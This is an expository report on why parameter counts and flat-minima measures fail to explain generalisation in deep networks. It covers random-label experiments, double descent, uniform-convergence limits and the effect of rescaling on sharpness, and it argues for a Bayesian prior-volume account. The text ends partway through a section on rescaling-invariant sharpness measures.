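# Why flat minima and parameter counts fail to explain generalisation in deep networks, and the Bayesian-volume alternative

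## What an explanation of generalisation has to do

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to make correct predictions on data not used in its training. Deep neural networks generalise well in practice, and theorists still disagree about why. Many of these networks have enough parameters, or adjustable numbers, to reproduce almost any training data, even data with no pattern in it, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a network will predict well on other data. One long-standing explanation uses the number of parameters as the measure of a model's complexity. Another is that networks that generalise well are at flat minima, where small changes to the parameters worsen the fit only slightly. A third is based on how much of the space of possible parameter settings produces the same function as the trained network.

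### Training, testing and the gap between them

The usual setting for this debate is supervised classification, in which a model receives an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". The model is trained on a set S of m inputs with their correct labels, which the theory assumes are independent draws from a single distribution. The training error is the fraction of S that the model labels wrongly. The test error is the probability that it wrongly labels a new draw from the same distribution, which researchers estimate using a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. If a network fits S perfectly, its training error is zero, so the gap equals the test error.

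Training begins from random parameters and reduces a loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. It uses the loss instead of the error count because the error count changes in jumps and so has no slope to follow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of training examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the parameters. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, describes the surface's curvature at each point. Its large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss climbs quickly, and its eigenvalues near zero to directions in which the loss hardly changes.

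An overparameterised network has more parameters than training examples. Large language models often don't fit this description, as Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, but image classifiers normally do, and SGD routinely brings their training error to zero. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describe the resulting puzzle by counting. With C classes and T test inputs, there are C^T ways to label the test inputs, all compatible with a perfect score on the training set. For two classes and 100 test inputs, that is about 10^30 labellings. A learner that picked among them uniformly at random would do no better than guessing, yet trained networks consistently end up in the tiny minority that label most of the test inputs correctly.

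Networks must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the training data over others, a preference called inductive bias. No such preference helps with every problem, because the no-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that all learners perform equally badly when averaged over every possible target function. An explanation of generalisation thus has to identify a preference that networks have and give a reason to think that real data suit it. Mingard and colleagues also separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the practical question of how to make a good network a little better. A change of batch size that moves test accuracy by a point or two is mainly evidence about the practical question.

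### From parameters to functions

Different parameter settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, gives a new point in parameter space but leaves the prediction for every input unchanged. The parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting w the function that the network computes at w, is therefore many-to-one. In most experiments on this subject, a "function" is a list of labels, one for each input in the training and test sets. Two networks that agree on all those labels count as computing the same function, even if one is more confident.

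Now suppose that someone draws parameters at random from a fixed distribution, commonly the one that supplies the starting point for training. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network so drawn computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] p(w) dw

The bracketed term equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and p(w) is the probability density from which the parameters are drawn. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) interpret P(f) as a volume in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks*. This volume is the share of parameter space that maps to f, weighted by p(w).

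Training data enter through Bayes' rule, which is unusually simple when the network must fit S without error. A function either reproduces all the labels in S or it does not, so

P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P(f|S) is the posterior probability of f given the training set S. P(S) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S, which equals the chance that a network with randomly drawn parameters fits S.

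An imaginary network for telling cats from dogs can compute only four functions, whose prior masses are invented. Cats and dogs are equally common, and S contains both.

| Function | Prior mass | Fits S? | Posterior | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers "cat" every time | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: uses a sound rule | 0.30 | yes | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| C: uses a rough rule | 0.15 | yes | 0.30 | 0.20 |
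| D: memorises S, guesses elsewhere | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The evidence is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50, and dividing each surviving function's prior by it gives the posterior. B, C and D keep their prior ratio of 6 to 3 to 1 because all three fit S equally well. A draw from this posterior has an expected test error of about 0.12. If B and D exchange their prior masses, the expected error rises to about 0.36, although the four functions and the training set are unchanged. The evidence stays at 0.50, so it does not show which of the fitting functions generalises well.

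Bayes' rule does not imply that SGD will end at B six times in ten. SGD follows gradients and does not sample from a posterior, so experiments are needed to determine whether its results nevertheless resemble posterior samples.

### A guarantee from prior mass

A short argument connects P(f) to test error. Its conclusion, which this report calls the weighted Occam bound, goes back at least to a 1998 paper by David McAllester.

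A single function f with test error ε agrees with one random example with probability 1 − ε. It agrees with all of m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that a bad function fits the training set by luck therefore shrinks exponentially as m grows.

The trouble is that there are many bad functions, and any of them might be the lucky one. The union bound deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Choose a total risk of failure δ, say 5%, and divide it among the functions in proportion to their prior mass, so that f receives the share P(f)δ. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, proves a close relative of the bound by the same division. The chance of a lucky fit stays within the share of f as long as e^(−εm) ≤ P(f)δ. Taking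 logarithms, this holds whenever ε is at least (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ)/m. The prior masses sum to 1, so the shares sum to δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function f that fits all m examples satisfies

test error of f ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / m.

Suppose that ln 1/P(f) = 50, which means that about two random draws in 10^22 would produce f. With m = 500 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (50 + 3.0)/500, or about 0.11. So 500 examples give a useful guarantee even for a function with a tiny prior probability, because the prior enters the bound only through its logarithm. The same is true of δ, so reducing it from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the bound only to about 0.12. If ln 1/P(f) were 500, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

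The proof requires a countable set of functions and a prior fixed before anyone sees the data. (If the functions are lists of labels on a pool of inputs, the pool must also be fixed beforehand.) Wilson stresses that the prior need not have generated the data or even play any part in training; a poor choice only makes the bound loose. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, compare choosing the prior to betting on which functions will turn up. Placing the bet after the result is known would invalidate the argument, because one could then put all the prior mass on whatever function training produced. In the example above, the formula would then give a test error below 0.006 even for D, which memorises and guesses.

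The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a small P(f) means that f lacks a guarantee, not that it generalises badly. The derivation also doesn't use simplicity, despite the reference to Occam's razor. A prior concentrated on a few very complicated functions would give those functions excellent guarantees. Mingard and colleagues note that the literature sometimes confuses a small class of hypotheses with a class of simple ones. The bound supports a preference for simple functions only if there is separate evidence that the prior of a real network concentrates on them.

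The same formula produces the parameter count. Weights on a computer have finite precision, so a network with d parameters of b bits each has 2^(bd) possible settings. McAllester treats each setting as a separate hypothesis with equal prior mass, so the term ln 1/P(f) becomes bd ln 2, which is proportional to the number of parameters. For a million 32-bit parameters and 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 444, but the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

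That calculation assigns every setting the full penalty of bd ln 2, as though no two settings computed the same function. If N settings compute f, the uniform prior over settings gives f a mass of N/2^(bd), and the penalty drops to bd ln 2 − ln N. The parameter count is the special case N = 1. N can differ enormously between two functions that the same network can compute, and counting parameters gives no information about that difference.

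### Ranking, guarantees and causes

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines a complexity measure as a quantity that should rise with the generalisation gap and can be computed without held-out data. Parameter count, sharpness and ln 1/P(f) are all complexity measures. Excluding held-out data is essential because, as *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) observes, test-set error gives a precise estimate of generalisation but does not explain it.

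At a minimum, a measure should rank trained networks correctly, giving higher values to those with larger gaps. The usual score for this is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs).

The coefficient τ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and is near 0 for unrelated ones. If four networks have complexity values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and generalisation gaps of 2%, 5%, 4% and 9%, the two rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, the middle two networks, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because τ depends only on order, the units of the measure don't affect it. But τ averages over all pairs, so a fairly high value can hide one kind of change, such as added depth, for which the measure always predicts the wrong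 direction. Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaged scores for this reason, and argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction.

A measure may also yield an upper bound on the error rate, which is informative only if it is below 1. Theorists call a bound above 1 vacuous. For two equally common classes, even 0.6 is disappointing, since guessing achieves 0.5. Bounds well below 1 exist for large networks. Wilson cites one of 16.6%, at 95% confidence, for a model with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A measure can rank networks well without any theorem behind it, so a low bound is not the same as a correct ranking. Even a valid bound can get the trends wrong. Valle-Pérez and Louis point to published bounds that grow as the training set grows, while the measured error falls.

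The hardest requirement to meet is that changing the measure should change the test error. Jiang and colleagues warn that a training setting such as batch size or network width may alter both the measure and the gap, so that the two move together even though neither affects the other. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from support vector machines, older classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. A vector w defines the boundary, and the training rule picks the shortest w that keeps every training point at or beyond a set score. The length of w then reflects how widely the classes are separated, and so how easy the problem is, and there is a valid error bound in terms of that length. Yet only the direction of w affects the predictions, so multiplying w by ten after training increases the measure tenfold and leaves the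 test error unchanged.

Interventions during training are harder to interpret. A researcher can add the measure to the loss as a penalty and see whether test error improves. Jiang and colleagues note that if it does not, the penalty may have made optimisation harder, or SGD may already have been keeping the measure low without it. The trick with w cannot change P(f), because for a fixed prior P(f) changes only if the function does. But this means a researcher can vary P(f) only by moving to another function or by altering the prior, through the architecture or the distribution of the random weights. Changing the architecture or that distribution may also affect training.

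## Networks that memorise random labels: the case against counting parameters

A network with more parameters than training examples might still be unable to memorise them, because its architecture or training could prevent it from learning most of the functions its parameter count would allow. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training image classifiers on random labels.

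### The random-label experiment

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each network trained once on the true labels and once on random ones, with the same images and training settings.

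The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (extra training images made by randomly cropping the originals). All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
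| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy is at the 10% expected from guessing. Surprisingly, Inception memorised the 50,000 random training labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than learning the real ones. It also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, it still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.20% of the random labels.

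Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each, using only 2n + d weights. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. One can project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and give each input a unit that switches on just before it. Working from left to right, one can then set each unit's output weight to correct the value at its own input without changing the value at any earlier one. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiment SGD did find weights that fit the random labels.

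Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated fits, helps networks generalise on real data, but they can generalise without it. Turning off both weight decay and augmentation lowered Inception's CIFAR-10 test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet the drop was much larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but the lower figure is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation also does not reliably prevent memorising. With weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

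### Why no measure of the architecture alone can work

The small Inception has 1,649,402 parameters whether it is trained on true or random labels. Its generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Adding the optimiser's settings doesn't help, because those were the same too.

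If a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for every possible source of data, it must also hold for random labels. The gap there is about 0.90, so the bound cannot be much lower. For real photographs, it therefore guarantees accuracy little better than guessing.

When the networks in the table are trained on true labels, the one with the fewest parameters has the largest gap, 49 points, and the one with the second most has the smallest. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that having fewer parameters does not guarantee a smaller gap.

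The argument also covers subtler measures of what an architecture can do. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a set of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way using two labels. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points can be split in all sixteen. With m training examples and VC dimension d, the standard bound on the generalisation gap is of order √(d ln m / m), which is useful only if m is much larger than d.

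VC dimension and parameter count can differ enormously. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can give any pattern of signs to suitably placed points. For the networks in the experiment, both numbers are too large to give a useful bound. If a network could produce only a tiny fraction of all labellings of its training images, it would almost certainly be unable to fit a labelling drawn at random. Since SGD fitted the random labels, the VC dimension is very probably comparable to the number of training images or larger, which makes the bound vacuous. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, this doesn't refute the theory. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every data distribution, but a network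 without such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice.

The weighted Occam bound with equal prior mass on every parameter setting is already vacuous for a network with a million parameters. For the small Inception, which has 1.6 million, the bound rises to about 710 at 32 bits per parameter. Even one bit per parameter would give a bound of about 22, which is still vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

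Random labels are an artificial test, and Jiang and colleagues warn that correlations obtained by varying the fraction of random labels may not carry over to ordinary training. Passing this test is therefore not enough reason to trust a measure, but failing it still counts against the measure, because a bound meant to hold for all data must also hold for randomly labelled data.

### Test error that falls again

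Enlarging a model that already fits its training data perfectly can improve its predictions. If the parameter count were the right measure of complexity, it should make them worse. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the improvement in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their simplest model computes N fixed, random features of each input and learns only the coefficients that combine them. They trained it on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As N grew, test error followed a pattern called double descent. It first fell and then rose, as textbooks would predict, and peaked at N = 10,000, the smallest number that allowed a perfect fit, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past that point the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.

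Two-layer networks trained by SGD on 4,000 digits behaved similarly. Their test error peaked near 40,000 parameters (only about 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each combination of training example and output class. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed the same pattern.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to how the fitting procedure chooses among perfect fits. At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the data and may need huge coefficients to do so. With more features, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. In an example with ten data points, the scaled norm of the coefficients (a measure of their overall size) fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, so the larger model learned a smoother function.

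The procedure for fitting random features favours small norms by design, but the idea that SGD does the same on ordinary networks is partly conjecture. Even if it does, small norms cannot fully explain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with the minimum-norm solution of a linear model and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

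Double descent is also easy to miss, because the peak is narrow and stopping training early can hide it. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a perfect fit to ImageNet might take a billion parameters, which would mean that many ImageNet networks have too few parameters to reach the peak. That estimate seems too high for fitting labels, as opposed to exact output values, because Inception reproduced 95% of random ImageNet labels with a small fraction of that number. Curth and colleagues object that, for several methods other than deep networks, the curve returns to the textbook U shape if one plots error against an effective number of parameters. If so, the raw count was the wrong horizontal axis, and the objection does little to support counting parameters.

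### Counting only the functions that training reaches

Parameter counting may fail because it includes functions that SGD never produces from real data. After 2016 many theorists tried to exclude these functions, for example by considering only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Their bounds still relied on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to true error for every function in the chosen class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where this requirement fails even when the class contains only functions that training produces, all with test error near zero.

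Each input in their linear example has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label of +1 or −1, and D coordinates of random noise, where D is far larger than the number of training examples m. A single pass of gradient descent from zero produces weights equal to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label. The noise adds a random amount, typically about 32√(m/D) in size, which is negligible if D is large enough, so the classifier generalises almost perfectly. The weights also contain a copy of each training input's own noise, which adds about 32 more to that input's score for the correct label.

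If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input, with the signals and labels unchanged, the scores for the correct labels become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the altered set is exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence lets a theorist ignore a small fraction of unlucky data sets, but the ignored sets must be the same for every classifier. Here each classifier has a different bad data set, so the resulting bound is close to 1.

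Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The network had low error on fresh points, but it misclassified every point in a data set made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training points.

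That last step is a conjecture, and the proof does not rule out several other approaches. It concerns two-sided bounds, which also forbid the training error from being much *higher* than the true error. The bad data sets violate only that half of the requirement, so a purely one-sided bound could avoid the problem, although Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern the average error of a distribution over models, do not avoid it in these examples. Uniform convergence might still work for training with weight decay. It does work for a modified version of the linear example, in which deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and an informative bound. Stability arguments, which ask how much the learned function changes when one training example changes, might also work, but they would have to take the labels into account. Zhang and colleagues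 note that the usual worst-case version ignores the labels and so fails the random-label test.

### A large class with unequal weights

Wilson replies that none of this is peculiar to deep networks or requires a new theory of generalisation. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150 whose coefficients are penalised more heavily the higher the power they multiply. When the data lie on a line, the fitted curve is nearly a line, because using the higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit, but the polynomial can still use those powers to fit noise. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that it favours some functions over others without ruling any out. In tests on three problems of varying complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every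 training set size.

A Gaussian process, which places a prior directly on functions and can correspond to infinitely many parameters, also fitted CIFAR-10 with partly random labels perfectly. Its test accuracy declined gradually as more labels were altered, much as the networks' did. A linear model with random features reproduced double descent. These effects can therefore arise without deep networks, although deep networks may produce them for a different reason.

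Wilson argues that bounds which weight hypotheses individually pass the random-label test. A calculation with the weighted Occam bound confirms this for any prior. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and each function agrees with exactly one of them. Since the prior masses sum to 1, the functions that fit a randomly drawn labelling have a combined mass of 10^−50,000 on average. For nearly every such labelling, ln 1/P(f) is therefore at least about 50,000 × ln 10, and the bound is at least about ln 10, or 2.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for random labels. True labels are not a random draw, so a prior fixed in advance can give far more mass to functions that fit them.

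Wilson uses a prior under which a network f that compresses to C bits has ln 1/P(f) of roughly C ln 2. To guarantee an error below 50% after a perfect fit to 50,000 images, the compressed network could be no larger than about 4.5 kilobytes, whereas the small Inception's weights occupy 6.6 megabytes. The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 came from networks confined to a much smaller space of parameters, so compression on this scale is difficult but not hopeless. Such a bound applies to the compressed network, which often performs nearly as well as the original.

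Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a compression bound offers a different kind of explanation from the VC theorem. The VC theorem implies that a small function class has a small generalisation gap, whatever the data are like. A compression bound is low only if some function that fits the data is compressible under the chosen prior, which is a substantive assumption about the learning problem. They are right that calling the prior's preference for certain functions "simplicity" doesn't justify it. But the bound is valid without this assumption, which is needed only to explain why the bound is low, and anyone can check its value by compressing the trained network.

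The random-label experiment therefore doesn't rule out complexity control as an explanation of generalisation, provided that it doesn't penalise all parameter settings equally. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use an effective number of hypotheses, which is about one divided by the prior probability of the target function, however many parameters the network has.

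## Rescaling a ReLU network: one function, flat or sharp

Storing every weight of a trained network at 32 bits is wasteful if rounding most of them would do no harm. In the 1990s Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, built a theory of generalisation on this observation, which they developed further in *Flat Minima* (1997). A flat minimum, in their definition, is a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays roughly constant. To measure its size, they put a box around a set of weights that fits the data to within some tolerance. The half-width Δ_i is how far weight i can move in either direction, with all the other weights moving too, before the error exceeds the tolerance. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is then

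B = −Σ log₂ Δ_i.

A weight that can be off by 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits to specify, and one that can be off by only 0.001 takes about 10. Flat minima therefore have short descriptions, which the minimum description length principle favours.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added B to the training loss and tested the method on 200 noisy points from two classes, where no classifier could get below 9.27% error. In ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and their method ended at most 0.25 points above it. But their method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of flatness.

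### Large batches and sharp minima

Two decades later, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used flatness to explain why networks trained with large batches generalise worse. They trained six networks from five random starting points each, using batches of 256 examples and then batches of a tenth of the training set. They continued training until the loss stopped improving, and average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

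Their measure of sharpness comes from a search for the highest loss near the trained weights. Each weight w_i may move by at most r(|w_i| + 1), where r is a small number, and

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss nearby − loss at w) / (1 + loss at w).

The table gives test accuracies in per cent and sharpness for r = 0.001. TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

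| Network and data | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
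| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

All six networks did worse with large batches, and their minima were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp. Keskar and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradient. A gradient computed from a small batch is a rough estimate, and its errors can push the weights out of a narrow basin but not a wide one.

Accuracy consistently fell as sharpness rose, but the size of the drop didn't match the size of the rise. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, whereas on the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also found that remedies such as data augmentation narrowed the accuracy gap while the minima stayed relatively sharp. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points out that batch size also affects how far the weights move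 during training, with small-batch runs ending farther from their starting weights. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes later experiments in which adjusting the number of weight updates closed the accuracy gap completely.

### The same function at different curvatures

Many later studies compute sharpness directly from the Hessian at a minimum. Adding independent random noise of small standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss on average by ρ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The worst perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.

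*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, for squared loss and an exact fit, the part of the Hessian that involves the second derivatives of the network's output vanishes, because it has the prediction error as a factor. The remaining part depends only on the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and the Hessian's trace is the average squared length of that gradient.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem with these measures. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. With a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, the loss is

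L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

Every point on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function, f(x) = x. The gradient of the output at x = 1 is (b, a), so on the curve the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). By either measure the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp as the first, although the two networks give identical predictions for every input.

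Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the same thing happens in ReLU networks of any size. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next layer by α without changing the function. Since the loss is the same before and after, differentiating it twice gives

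H_new = D H D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight of the first layer and α for each weight of the second. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second grow by α², and the mixed ones stay as they were. With α = 10, the Hessian of the small example goes from four ones to 0.01 and 100 on the diagonal, with ones elsewhere.

Rescaling can therefore make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. A nonzero Hessian at a minimum has at least one positive diagonal entry, γ. If γ belongs to the second layer, rescaling turns it into α²γ, which grows without limit as α increases. If γ belongs to the first layer, it grows without limit as α shrinks towards zero. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as big as any diagonal entry, so it also grows without limit. The trace does too, because the Hessian has no negative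 eigenvalues at a minimum.

Allowing a few steep directions in the definition of flatness doesn't solve the problem. In a deeper network, one can shrink the weights in every layer except the smallest and enlarge the weights in that layer to keep the function the same. If the Hessian has rank 1,000 and the smallest layer has 100 weights, this rescaling can push at least 900 eigenvalues above any chosen limit.

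The measure of Keskar and colleagues has a related weakness. Shrinking a layer enough makes setting it to zero a small perturbation, so the search region then includes a network with constant output and high loss. The measure lets large weights move farther, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the small example with r = 0.001, their sharpness is about nine times as high at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), instead of 50 times. Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness in random 100-dimensional subspaces, and Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for that version in ordinary ReLU networks.

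Rescaling can sharpen a minimum without limit, but can flatten it only to a limit: on the curve ab = 1, a² + b² is never less than 2. The argument therefore refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly, but leaves open whether sufficiently flat ones generalise well. Weight normalisation, a common technique that expresses a layer's weights as a length s times the direction of a vector v, removes this limit. Multiplying v by α leaves the network's function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by α², so the minimum can be made arbitrarily flat in those coordinates.

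One reply is that training may never reach the extreme rescalings. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) shows that arbitrarily sharp minima exist for a wider class of symmetries, but it also proves that training a deep linear network converges to a single value of sharpness. Sharpness could therefore still correlate with test error among networks trained by SGD. But any such correlation would depend on how training balances the layers, which is a property of training rather than of the learned function.

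### Infinite volume and finite prior mass

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly as low, not by curvature. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this size is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, so it cannot distinguish these minima from one another.

In the small example, the low-loss region is the strip |ab − 1| < e, where e is a small tolerance. For a given positive a, b can lie between (1 − e)/a and (1 + e)/a, a range of width 2e/a. The part of the strip between a = 1 and a = 10 has area 2e ln 10, or about 4.6e. The part between a = 10 and a = 100 has the same area, as does the part for each further factor of ten, so the total area is infinite.

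The general proof starts with a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum and rescales it. If the two layers have the same number of weights, the box changes shape but keeps its volume, and a large enough α moves it so that it no longer overlaps the original box. Rescaling repeatedly gives infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume, all in one connected low-loss region. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, rescaling multiplies the volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), so a single box can grow without limit when n₁ and n₂ differ.

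The bit count B has the same defect. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second. Doubling the first-layer weights and halving the second-layer weights leaves the function unchanged, but it doubles every Δ_i in the first layer and halves every Δ_i in the second. B therefore falls by 78,400 − 1,000 = 77,400 bits. This saving is spurious because B counts only the precision of each weight and omits its range, which must be larger for larger weights. A prior over the weights adds the part of the code that accounts for range.

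Suppose a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The prior mass of the strip is the probability that their product lies within e of 1. The product has a density of about 0.134 at 1, so for small e the mass is about 2e × 0.134, or 0.27e. With e = 0.1, roughly one pair in 37 lands in the strip. Replacing the linear hidden unit with a ReLU would exclude negative values of a and halve the mass. The long arms of the strip contribute almost nothing, since the prior density at (10, 0.1) is about 5 × 10^−22 times that at (1, 1).

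The prior thus assigns a finite probability to a region of infinite area. This probability depends only on the product ab, which determines the function, so it is the same wherever on the curve training stops. In any network, P(f) likewise depends only on the function, not on which of its parameter settings training finds.

However, the mass of the strip depends on the prior. If a and b have standard deviations of 0.5 instead of 1, it drops to about 0.028e, roughly a tenth of its former value. This adds only 2.2 to ln 1/P(f) in the weighted Occam bound, but the difference could be far larger with millions of weights.

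The prior density must also change with the coordinates. Suppose we replace a with a new parameter c, where a = c³. The matching density for c is the old density at c³ multiplied by 3c², which keeps the mass of the strip at 0.27e. Giving c a standard normal distribution instead would define a different prior, under which the mass is about 0.14e.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) similarly argues that any measure of distance gives the same flatness in all coordinates, provided that one transforms the measure correctly. Flatness then no longer depends on the choice of coordinates, but (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are still different points. Their curvatures under ordinary distance, correctly transformed, are still 2 and 100.01. Removing that difference requires a measure of distance that treats the two points alike.

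### Measures of sharpness that survive rescaling

The simplest repair is to let each weight move in proportion to its own size, which amounts to dropping the "+ 1" from the rule of Keskar and colleagues. The result is elementwise adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, adopted for their experiments. It is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations δ with

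√(Σ (δ_i/w_i)²) ≤ ρ.

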